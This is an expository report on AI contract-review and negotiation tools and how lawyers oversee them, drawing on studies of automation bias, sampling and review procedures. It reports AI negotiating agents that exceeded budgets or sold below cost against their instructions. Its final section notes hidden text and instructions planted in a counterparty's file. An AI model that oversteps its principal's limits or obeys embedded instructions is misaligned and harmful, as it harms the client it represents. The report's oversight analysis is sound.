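Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate simulated catering contracts. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but in about 15% of cases an agent accepted terms that left it worse off than no deal. The agents did well when prices and deliveries were predictable. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

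The agents also left out optional terms on what should happen if a delivery fell short, unless the researchers prompted them to include some. Neither side's agent added the terms the other had left out. Agreement between two agents is therefore weak evidence that either has understood the deal.

An error in an opening offer may be especially persistent. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that AI negotiators could state what the other side wanted but did not reliably use that knowledge. Opening offers and small accommodations affected the results more than any multi-round plan did. If the hospital's agent misreads the playbook and opens with a cap of two months' fees instead of twelve, the cap may never return to twelve in later rounds.

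The person represented may not notice a poor result either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, who could not intervene. Some parallel runs mixed two models, so that some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65, and Haiku sold it for $38, but people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Colleagues trading household goods are very different from a hospital negotiating with its supplier, but a company that doesn't recognise a bad deal has no reason to look for the error behind it.

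Strict instructions do not always prevent an agent from making a bad deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets and some sellers' agents sold below cost, although their instructions forbade both. Those models are now old. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* describes an Anthropic trial from September 2026 in which agents swapped books on behalf of 201 employees. Moving from the company's cheapest model to a stronger one improved results six times as much as telling an agent to be ruthless.

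An error may also be hard to trace afterwards. The American Arbitration Association says most deals between AI agents currently lack verifiable terms, according to Law360's *AAA Rolls Out Protocol For AI Agent Transactions*.

### Errors that the other side corrects, and those it leaves

Negotiation itself removes some errors. When the hospital demands "immediate" repairs, the supplier's lawyer can point to the four-hour limit, and the hospital may drop the demand before anyone trades a concession for it. The supplier's lawyer also has a strong reason to find any error that costs the supplier money, and will object if the hospital's tool proposes an edit that accidentally makes the supplier liable twice for the same loss.

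The lawyer has no such reason to correct the missed exclusion. A missed term stays in the draft, where it harms the hospital and usually benefits the supplier. If the supplier spoke up, it would lose that benefit and might prompt the hospital to look harder at the rest of the draft. The law also generally lets the supplier keep quiet about a term that the hospital could have read. Scott and colleagues note that a party can later use a hidden "landmine" as leverage in a dispute, which makes silence even more valuable.

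As a result, negotiation tends to correct errors that harm one party and leave those that harm the other. Suppose an AI-written template contains 20 errors, of which ten harm the hospital and ten harm its suppliers. A supplier's lawyer corrects eight of the ten that harm the supplier and leaves the rest. This removes 40% of the errors, but ten of the remaining twelve harm the hospital.

However, a supplier that hopes for a renewal may point out an obvious slip to keep the hospital's trust. Both sides also have reason to fix a broken cross-reference if neither can predict how a court would read it.

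A tool can also catch errors that the hospital inherited. Few hospitals would pay a lawyer to reread 200 signed contracts, but software can quickly search them all for the staffing exclusion. Errors in signed contracts may be common. Spellbook, which sells AI contract software, examined more than 3,000 contracts that companies had filed with the American securities regulator over two decades. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) reports Spellbook's own figures, which include a high-risk rate of 2.5%. However, the tool that first missed the exclusion may well miss it again unless the hospital adds a rule about it or uses a model with different weaknesses.

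Whether anyone then corrects the template depends on who maintains it. *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes* (Drahozal, 2024) considers standard arbitration clauses, some of which come from the institutions that run arbitrations. An outside provider like this seems more likely to revise its wording after a mistaken court decision than the law firms that copied the *pari passu* clause. A hospital template that nobody is specifically responsible for is more like the bond contracts, and the exclusion could stay in it for years after someone notices it.

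## Whether lawyers catch the tools' mistakes

People who review an AI system's legal work catch many of its mistakes if they have something specific to check. In the most relevant experiment so far, law students reviewing court files corrected most of an AI assistant's wrong answers, but accepted some that they would probably have avoided without the assistant. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on contracts. A missed clause is harder to catch than a wrong answer, because nothing draws the lawyer's attention to it.

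### Approval and effective oversight

A lawyer who clicks "Accept All" and sends the redline has formally approved it. Oversight is effective only if the lawyer is in a position to find and correct the tool's errors, which requires

- knowledge of the law, the deal and the tool's usual weaknesses
- time to look for errors
- access to the contract itself as well as the tool's summary
- authority to change the result, even if that delays the signature
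- a judgment that the tool has not already shaped.

A lawyer who reads the tool's "liability: within policy" before turning to the clause on page 31 will probably ask fewer questions about the cap than one who starts with the clause, and may not notice the effect. One of the experts interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* warned that tools meant to support decisions can gradually come to make them.

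*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes lawyers who approved work they were responsible for without knowing that it needed checking. In the first American cases about invented citations, lawyers repeatedly told judges they had not known that AI could make things up, or had thought the software was equivalent to a legal database.

Review can be a formality without any AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* examined debt cases in Los Angeles, where a court can rule for the creditor if the debtor never responds. The court's staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. The court had granted all 92 requests for judgment in a random sample, but the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

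### Why a miss is harder to catch than a false alarm

Suppose the scheduling agreement has 120 clauses, ten of which are problems. A tool with 90% recall and 75% precision flags 12 clauses, nine of them real problems and three false alarms. The lawyer can find all three false alarms by reading those 12 clauses. The problem the tool missed is among the other 108. The lawyer would have to read about half of those, on average, to find it, and would not know to stop there without knowing how many problems the tool missed.

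The absence of a flag is also reassuring. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on software that supports doctors' decisions, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating a missing alert as evidence that all is well, regardless of how often the software misses problems. It argues from theory that this becomes more dangerous as people trust the software more.

Some of that reassurance is justified. In the example, the chance that a particular clause is a problem falls from about 8% to below 1% if the tool does not flag it. But a lawyer would be wrong to feel equally sure about the whole contract. If the tool has a 10% chance of missing each of the ten problems, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that it misses at least one.

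The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence from aviation and monitoring work that automation bias led users of older systems to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the systems had not flagged. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews small experiments in which people read scans much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

People may check AI output more carefully after they have seen it fail. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how carefully they verified AI output by hand. Those who had come across invented citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The survey cannot show that these encounters caused the more careful checking, but that explanation is plausible. If so, lawyers will learn much more slowly from missed clauses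 than from invented cases, because a missed exit fee may not come to light for three years, by which time the lawyer may have left.

### What a lawyer and a tool miss together

Suppose a tool finds 90% of problem clauses, and a lawyer who reads the whole contract without seeing the tool's results finds 80%. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the problem clauses. If the lawyer reads only the clauses the tool flagged, the lawyer cannot catch the 10% it missed.

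Real errors are rarely unrelated. The staffing exclusion on page 4 is hard for a tool to connect with the liability cap on page 31, and it is hard for a tired lawyer for the same reason. The tool and the lawyer may also work from the same playbook, so neither will look for a problem that it leaves out. The lawyer might still find 80% of all problems but only half of those that the tool misses:

| Who reads what | Problems missed out of 100 |
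|---|---|
| Lawyer alone, whole contract | 20 |
| Tool, and a lawyer who reads only the flagged clauses | 10 |
| Tool, and a lawyer who reads everything and finds half of the tool's misses | 5 |
| Tool, and a lawyer who reads everything, with unrelated errors | 2 |

On these figures, even a lawyer who reads only the flagged clauses misses fewer problems than a lawyer without a tool. But the figures in the table hold only if the lawyer accepts every correct flag. A lawyer who wrongly dismissed one correct flag in ten would miss another nine problems, for a total of 19, and the tool's advantage would almost disappear.

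A buyer therefore needs to know how many of the tool's misses the lawyer finds, which the lawyer's overall recall does not show. In Harvey's comparison, its tool and the lawyers made different kinds of mistakes, which gives some reason for optimism. However, those lawyers worked separately from the tool, and a lawyer who sees the tool's results first may repeat its errors.

### The Stanford experiment with court files

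The researchers who examined the Los Angeles debt cases also built an assistant for reviewing them. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly divided them into two groups. Each student reviewed 12 cases for up to ten minutes each and decided whether the file met each of seven requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. One group worked unaided, while the other saw the assistant's recommendations, each with quotations or tables from the file and a link to the source page.

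Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, reported a 5.6% gain in accuracy. The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47% fewer about the last payment.

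When the assistant was wrong, students who had seen its answer tended to do worse than unaided students, so it had led some of them into errors. This affected only a few cases for each requirement, and students gained more from the assistant's correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

The evidence that the assistant helped students find defects is weaker, because its main effect was to stop them from rejecting sound cases. Two of the seven requirements had no defective cases to find. Among the other five, the share of defects that students found rose for three, stayed at half for proof of who owned the debt, and fell by a single case, from 68% to 63%, for the debtor's address.

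The students also improved only slightly on the assistant's own work. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. The difference between the assistant alone and students with the assistant may be due to chance. On the date of the last payment, unaided students were wrong in 22% of reviews and the assistant in 13%. If those errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 3% of reviews, so someone who always chose the correct answer when the two differed would be right 97% of the time. Students with the assistant were right 88% of the time.

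The experiment used court files rather than contracts, and this difference matters most when a tool misses a problem. The students had to answer all seven questions, and the assistant quoted its evidence even when it found no problem. A contract-review tool that fails to flag a clause may show the lawyer nothing to check. The students were also new to the work and had more than twice as long per case as the court's staff. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should show whether people check less carefully once they are used to the assistant.

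### Trials of legal research and writing

Most other experiments on people working with legal AI have also used students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave sixty students four tasks, including drafting a contract. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Later tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before it answers, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The trial involved 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved the students' work and raised their productivity by 50% to 130% on five of six tasks. o1-preview deepened their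 analysis, and Vincent AI kept to real sources well enough that students using it did not introduce more hallucinations than students using no AI. But the trial only compared students using each tool with students using none. It did not grade the tools' own output, so it cannot show whether the students caught the tools' mistakes or added anything of their own.

The form of the AI's help also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues had 206 law students work with legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. When AI highlighted passages in the complaint, the students finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This may be because highlights take readers straight to the relevant words, while a careful reader still has to check a summary against the original.

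In April 2026, four professors at the University of Minnesota published a trial of how AI affects people's own legal reasoning. About 100 second- and third-year law students played junior lawyers. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes their four tasks:

1. Write a memo explaining a legal rule, based on five sources, in up to 75 minutes.
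2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes without the sources.
3. Apply the rule to a client's problem in a second memo, in up to an hour.
4. Revise the second memo in 20 minutes.

Half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first task, none used it for the second and third, and all used it for the revision.

Students who began with AI wrote better second memos than the others, even though they no longer had access to it. The professors had predicted that these students would understand the rule less well and do worse. Their first memos had also been better, by 50% to 70% according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the later advantage disappears once the analysis accounts for the quality of the first memo. AI seems to have helped the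 students understand the rule, and they kept that understanding. They had instructions to read the sources, check Gemini's answer against them and ask follow-up questions, so the result may not apply to someone who skips those steps.

Revising with Gemini went less well. Weak memos improved, but strong ones tended to get worse, and the paper reports "a modest deterioration" in many cases. Schwarcz suspects that students who were tired and short of time deferred too much to Gemini and did not notice when it made their wording less precise. Chance could explain part of the pattern, because an unusually good memo is likely to score lower the second time, and there was no group revising without AI to compare against.

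Contracts are particularly vulnerable to this kind of error. A lawyer might ask a tool to tidy the hospital's draft an hour before signature, and the tool might change "must repair" to "will work to repair". The new wording reads better but weakens the supplier's duty.

### Very little evidence from contract review

Experiments on contract review itself have not measured how many of a tool's mistakes lawyers catch. In LawGeex's 2018 comparison, the lawyers and the software reviewed the same agreements separately. A commentator quoted in Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* pointed out that those lawyers were fully focused, whereas in practice people rush reviews while waiting for a plane.

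*ContraVis* (2026) describes a tool that shows possible contradictions in a contract alongside the passages that conflict. Three experts tried it, and all agreed that it was useful for real contract review. One would use it at work, one was neutral, and the third preferred the AI assistant their firm already had. These opinions do not show how many contradictions the experts would have missed with or without the tool.

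The Stanford researchers cite another small test, in which four intellectual-property lawyers used a language model to check the licence terms of datasets. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the test did not quantify any change in their accuracy.

A better experiment would give lawyers realistic contracts with known problem clauses, some of which the tool misses. It would show the tool's flags to only some of the lawyers and compare how many of the missed clauses each group finds. Until somebody runs such an experiment, estimates for contracts have to rely on court files and evidence from other professions.

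### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Medicine has the most evidence, partly because researchers can compare a doctor's reading of a scan with a known answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, which is worrying for contract review because missed clauses are hard to find.

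Experience seems to protect against some of these errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times either way. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that a junior lawyer may accept a false alarm that a partner would dismiss.

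Training may not replace experience. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy.

The general public can be very trusting of AI. For *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran experiments with 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone were right about 46% of the time, while those with access to an AI were right 71% of the time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who consulted the AI followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. Access to the AI also raised people's confidence, even when about half of its answers were wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Lawyers may do better, because these participants had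 no client or licence to lose and automation bias appears to vary with accountability (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

Professionals can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI system or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The final results were still less accurate with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

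### Is the lawyer a formality?

The Stanford students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, and the second readers overturned many of the AI's wrong opinions. This suggests that human review is more than a formality when people have a definite answer to accept or reject, as they did in both studies. A lawyer who looks only at flagged clauses has no such answer for the rest of the contract, so even a skilled lawyer who works this way won't catch problems the tool failed to flag.

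The claim that a lawyer and a tool together do better than either alone combines two claims, that the pair does better than the lawyer and that it does better than the tool. There is fairly strong evidence that people do better with a good tool than without one, at least in well-defined searches. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Searching a contract for a list of known problems is a similar task.

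There is much less evidence that adding a person improves on a good tool. In Stanford's experiment the difference was about one percentage point. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez also reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The doctors with access apparently made poor use of answers that were better than their own; they did not defer too much. A lawyer could likewise dismiss correct flags, especially after several false alarms.

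Contract review has one advantage over diagnosis, which is that a lawyer can add any problem the tool missed to the list, while a doctor generally has to settle on one main diagnosis. If the lawyer also dismisses a flag only for a reason they could explain to a colleague, the lawyer and the tool together should nearly always find more problems than the tool alone. How many more depends on how much of the unflagged text the lawyer reads and how well, and nobody has measured either.

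### Junior lawyers and the skill to check

Lawyers learn to spot a bad clause partly by reading many ordinary ones. Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, argues that AI disrupts this apprenticeship by taking over the drafting and research through which juniors develop judgment. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) add that lawyers, especially juniors, often struggle to understand AI's answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them.

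Law firms share this worry. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a behavioural consultancy's report based on interviews with 16 senior leaders at commercial firms. The report warns that dependence on machines is impairing judgment, particularly among juniors. The interviews record what managers believe and do not measure anyone's skill. The consultancy recommends retraining lawyers' habits, and it may have a commercial interest in this advice because it could be hired to do the retraining.

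The best measurements come from colonoscopy, where AI can point out polyps on screen during the examination. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The drop could reflect other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

A more recent trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before the AI was introduced, 39.5% while they had it and 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the before and after figures did not differ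 significantly. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill, but it gives some reason to doubt that people quickly lose skills they already have.

The Norwegian trial is less reassuring about people who have never done the work without AI, because every doctor in it had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. A lawyer who qualifies in 2027 may never review 100 contracts without AI. The Minnesota trial suggests that AI can help someone like this learn, at least over three hours and with instructions to check the sources. Schwarcz still regards the long-term loss of skill as a big risk and says there are no data on it.

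The hospital's current lawyer knows from years of reading contracts that a definition of "Excluded Loss" can make a liability cap almost worthless, so they check the definition on page 4 even if the tool has flagged nothing there. A successor who has mostly read flagged clauses may have no reason to check it.

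## Oversight arrangements and the errors each one stops

A new lawyer at the hospital will read the definition on page 4 if the review procedure requires it, even without the experience to see why it matters. But no single procedure stops every kind of error. A lawyer who reviews only the tool's flags removes false alarms but does not catch the problems the tool missed. Hidden text and unmarked changes are easy to catch because ordinary software can find both. A harsh but visible term that a supplier has worded to get past the tool is the hardest to stop. Researchers have tested few of these arrangements on contracts, so the case for most of them relies on arithmetic and evidence from other legal work.

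Williams lists five choices for a lawyer when an AI tool's work takes a lot of effort to check. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts that are easy to check, check everything, or check some of the work and accept the risk on the rest. Most legal departments will choose the last option for most contracts, and must then decide which part to check.

### Who reads what, and for how long

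In the earlier example, the 120-clause scheduling agreement has ten problems, and the tool raises 12 flags, nine of them correct. Suppose the lawyer needs one minute to read each clause and six minutes to draft each change, so a review without the tool takes 120 + 10 × 6 = 180 minutes. With the tool, the lawyer spends ten minutes on setup and three minutes on each flag and its suggested edit.

| What the lawyer reads | Minutes | Minutes saved |
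|---|---|---|
| Everything, without the tool | 180 | 0 |
| Flagged clauses only | 46 | 134 |
| Flagged clauses and 30 others on high-stakes subjects | 76 | 104 |
| Flagged clauses, then everything else | 154 | 26 |
| Everything, then the flags | 166 | 14 |

These figures are invented, and they leave out the time needed to fix whatever the extra reading turns up.

Approving only the flagged clauses is almost four times as fast as working without the tool, so a firm that rewards speed may drift towards it without deciding to. Lawyers at the AI-based law firm Crosby still reviewed every output in July 2026, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby to Insure Its Agents for Legal Liability* (2026). Crosby's chief executive told Stanford Law School that engineers, researchers and lawyers meet three times a week to discuss any review that took more than about two hours. These meetings are a good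 way to find out what slows lawyers down, but a missed clause is more likely in a review that took ten minutes, so a firm that holds them should also reread some of its fastest work.

Reading everything before seeing the flags gives the hospital an opinion that the tool has not influenced. It takes only 12 minutes longer than reading everything afterwards, because the lawyer reads the 12 flagged clauses twice. Nobody has tested the two orders on contracts. The Minnesota students who started with AI did better later, but they were learning a legal rule, not searching for something the AI had left out. Seeing the AI's answer early is most likely to mislead in that kind of search.

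A busy lawyer will probably look at the flags first unless something prevents it. The software could withhold them until the lawyer has entered a list of problems. The two lists would also let the hospital estimate how many problems there are in all, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = found by tool × found by lawyer ÷ found by both

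Suppose 50 such contracts contain 500 problems. The tool finds 450 and the lawyer finds 400, including 375 that both find. The formula gives 450 × 400 ÷ 375 = 480. Together they found 475, so the estimate suggests that they missed five, when they missed 25. The estimate is too low because the lawyer tends to overlook the same problems as the tool. It is still useful as a minimum, and comparing the two lists shows how many of the tool's misses the lawyer catches.

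Few departments will pay for a full reading of every contract. If a lawyer costs £150 an hour, reading the 108 unflagged clauses costs £270. The tool misses one problem in this agreement, and if the lawyer would find it half the time, each extra problem found costs £540. Suppose instead the lawyer reads only 30 unflagged clauses, on subjects where a mistake is expensive, and half of the tool's misses are among them. That reading costs £75 and finds a problem in a quarter of contracts, so each problem found costs £300, and these are the problems that are most expensive to miss.

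For the hospital, those subjects would be liability, termination, renewal, price changes and staff data. The list must also include every definition these clauses use, such as the one on page 4.

Lighter checks are already normal where the volume is large. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI shakes up big law, threatening the billable hour* (2026), Martina Farkas of the law firm Linklaters recalled that lawyers used to go through thousands of contracts page by page before a merger, and said, "We don't do that anymore." *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tested a more selective method, in which an AI judge scores another model's answers about contracts so that people can concentrate on the doubtful ones. It estimates that this would cut human review time by about 30%. When people checked the answers the judge had filtered out, they gave them an average of 0.96 for correctness. That score is good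 enough for notice addresses, but perhaps not for a clause that could cost the hospital £5 million.

### Quotations for clauses without a flag

A tool can show the exact words behind each flag and link them to the page. The lawyer can then check the flag in seconds, and that ease matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking AI-suggested labels were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. If lawyers can accept an edit with one click but must write a reason to dismiss it, more false alarms will therefore get through. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove that bias.

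Quotations are more useful if the tool also provides them where it flags no problem. Suppose the hospital's playbook has 25 rules. The tool could show a row for each rule with the clause it relied on, its result and any defined terms in the clause. The row for liability would quote the six-month cap and list "Excluded Loss". A lawyer who sees that phrase has a reason to check page 4, even if the tool has marked the cap as within policy. At a minute per row, checking them all would take 25 minutes.

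This arrangement turns some silent misses into wrong answers, which people are better at catching. It also has the best experimental support of the arrangements here. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* tested an assistant that worked this way, and the researchers think theirs may be the first study of people working with legal AI to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy. But a negotiated contract, unlike those court files, can contain a problem that no rule on the list covers.

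A quotation also proves only that the words exist. Another clause may take back what the quoted one gives.

### Questions to the people who will perform the contract

The contract sets a ten-day deadline for the hospital to provide network access. A lawyer can't learn from the contract that the hospital's engineers need six weeks, so somebody has to ask them. Sending an engineer the whole contract for comments is unlikely to produce much. A lawyer will learn more by quoting one sentence and asking a specific question, such as "The supplier can miss its deadlines unless we give it network access within ten days. Can we?" The tool can help by listing every duty the hospital would take on and the department that would have to carry it out. Writing five questions might take the lawyer 15 minutes, though the answers may take days to arrive.

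The same questions can stop a lawyer from turning a false alarm into a demand on the supplier. Before asking for "immediate" repairs, the lawyer could ask a ward manager whether four hours is soon enough. If it is, the hospital has no reason to give up its notice period in exchange for faster repairs.

No experiment has measured how many errors such questions catch. They are most useful for operational duties, and will do little to uncover a subtle flaw in a liability clause unless somebody asks the manager what a failure would cost. At this hospital, a failure would mean paying for temporary staff.

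### A second tool built on a different model

Definely's *Why review needs to be structurally independent of drafting* argues that a contract should be checked by different technology from the one that drafted it, because a similar model tends to repeat the drafting model's failures and to approve its text instead of testing it. Definely sells review software and gains if customers buy separate products for drafting and review, but the research on correlated errors supports its reasoning. That research also gives buyers a reason to ask which model each product runs on before paying for two.

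If two tools have a correlation of 0.40, as measured between different models on forecasting questions, the second would catch about 54 of every 100 problems that the first missed. On these assumptions, the lawyer would find about as many by reading all 108 unflagged clauses. If the second tool adds eight flags, checking them takes 24 minutes. A legal department with half an hour to spare could therefore reasonably buy a second tool before paying for a second reading. The lawyer's advantage is having information that neither tool has, such as the hospital's plans for the winter.

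Second checks by AI are weakest at judging whether a source supports a claim made about it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested systems designed to find them. The best system reached an F1 of 68.8%, and all had the most trouble with misrepresented content, where a brief cites a real source but misstates what it means. The equivalent in contract review is a summary that quotes a clause correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

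A lawyer can also work first and use the tool as the second reviewer. In Mondaq's *AI Didn't Replace Lawyers. It Gave Us The 48-Page Contract*, a practitioner describes asking AI what a finished draft has missed. It typically offers six suggestions. Three are worthless, the lawyer has already rejected two, and every so often the sixth is worth researching. Dismissing the other five takes a few minutes, and this lawyer thinks the occasional good suggestion justifies that time.

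### Sampling the clauses without a flag

Litigation lawyers have long had to check what software sets aside. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents and may have millions to search. Software predicts which are relevant, and often nobody reads the rest. To estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, lawyers read an "elusion" sample. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in this work, defines this as a random sample of all the documents not due for production or human review.

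The hospital could do the same with clauses. Suppose 200 contracts contain 20,000 clauses that the tool did not flag, and a lawyer reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no problem. Under the statistical rule of three, after *n* clean results the true rate of problems is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 ÷ 300, or 1% of the unflagged clauses.

One per cent of 20,000 clauses is 200 misses. If the tool correctly flagged 900 problems in the same contracts, 200 misses would mean a recall of 900 ÷ 1,100, or 82%. A clean sample can therefore come from a tool that overlooks nearly one problem in five. If there are 100 misses, as in the earlier example of 200 contracts, the lawyer has a 22% chance of finding none of them in a sample of 300 clauses.

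Sampling offers even less protection against a term that a supplier has planted. A single planted clause has a chance of 300 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5%, of being in the sample. To have a 95% chance of including it, the lawyer would have to read 19,000 clauses. The outlook is much better for a clause that has spread. If the staffing exclusion is in all 200 contracts, the chance that at least one copy is in the sample is

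1 − (1 − 0.015)^200 ≈ 0.95

or 95%. The lawyer still has to recognise it, which means reading each sampled clause together with the clauses and definitions connected to it. At five minutes each, 300 clauses take 25 hours, or seven and a half minutes for each of the 200 contracts. A sample of clauses also cannot include a term that is missing from the contract.

Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, explain why a check is necessary even when reviewers feel confident. In a 1985 study, lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%. Although modern software easily outperforms the keyword searches they used, a modern reviewer's feeling of having found everything may be no more reliable.

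People also make mistakes with the documents they do read. In one experiment that Grossman and Cormack cite, human reviewers' recall ranged from 25% to 80% and averaged 59%. A sample from the discard pile cannot reveal those mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by the litigation specialist Douglas Forrest, gives an invented example in which recall estimated from such a sample is 76%. The estimate falls to 37% when the lawyers also sample the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. The article also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which one search's recall was estimated at 100% from the discard pile and 64% from a random sample of the whole collection.

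Forrest has advised plaintiffs, who usually want the other side to search more thoroughly. But the courts in two large American cases, one over insulin prices and the other over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, also refused to accept a sample drawn only from the discard pile.

For the hospital, the three groups to sample are the flags its lawyers accepted, the flags they dismissed and the clauses without a flag. Suppose the tool raised 1,200 flags, 900 of them correct, and missed 100 problems. The lawyers accepted 950 flags and dismissed 250, including 90 that were correct. Someone who samples only the unflagged clauses will treat all 950 accepted flags as real problems and estimate recall at 950 ÷ 1,050, or about 90%. The lawyers and the tool together actually caught 900 − 90 = 810 of the 1,000 problems, or 81%.

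Williams objects that these statistics do not suit AI-written text, because a new document is not a sample from a fixed collection. The objection is sound for redlines and summaries, but it does not apply to flags, because a contract has a fixed number of clauses and the tool either flags each one or does not.

Random samples are inefficient when problems are rare, and a targeted search can do better. The law firm Sidley describes a case in which one side read 2,397 randomly chosen documents from the discard pile and found two that were relevant. The other side then asked for a particular search of the same pile, which returned 28 documents, all relevant. The hospital should therefore also search its unflagged clauses for the kinds of problems that arose in past contracts.

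The hospital could also test the tool by planting known problems, as Shin did for training. Shin used 26 kinds of one-sided term, such as payment periods of more than 60 days, and listed three points that a good review of each should mention. If the tool found 54 of 60 planted problems, its recall on such problems would probably be between 80% and 96%. The lawyers could take the test too, on copies that stay in the building. The test covers only the problems somebody thought of planting. The hospital should repeat it after every software update, and Williams notes that a model's performance can change even while its version name stays the same.

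Philip Young, co-founder of Garfield.Law, the AI-based firm that recovers small debts, said in Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law* that he was checking everything before it went out and would later take a "risk-based sampling approach". The Law Gazette observed that checking every output personally would not be viable if the service took off. Starting with full checks makes sense because they show which kinds of work go wrong, and the firm can then sample those more heavily.

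### Receiving the other side's draft

When the supplier sends back a draft, the hospital should compare the whole document with the last version in its own files. Ordinary comparison software will find any change missing from the supplier's redline. The comparison should cover schedules, footnotes and any documents the contract refers to. It cannot help with the first draft, which has no earlier version, or with a bad definition that nobody has changed.

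Next, the hospital should make sure its tool and its lawyer read the same text. One way is to turn the pages into images, extract the words from the images and give the tool only those words. Software can then compare them with the text stored in the original file and flag anything that does not appear on the page. Most of these differences will be harmless, such as old comments or a misread table. The lawyer should keep the original file as evidence in case any text was hidden deliberately.

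The tool should also take instructions only from the hospital's lawyer and playbook, and treat everything in the supplier's file as material to analyse. Software developers can design for this by keeping instructions separate from the contract and labelling the contract as outside material. But language models sometimes still follow instructions in outside material, so the hospital should plan for this and limit the damage it can do.

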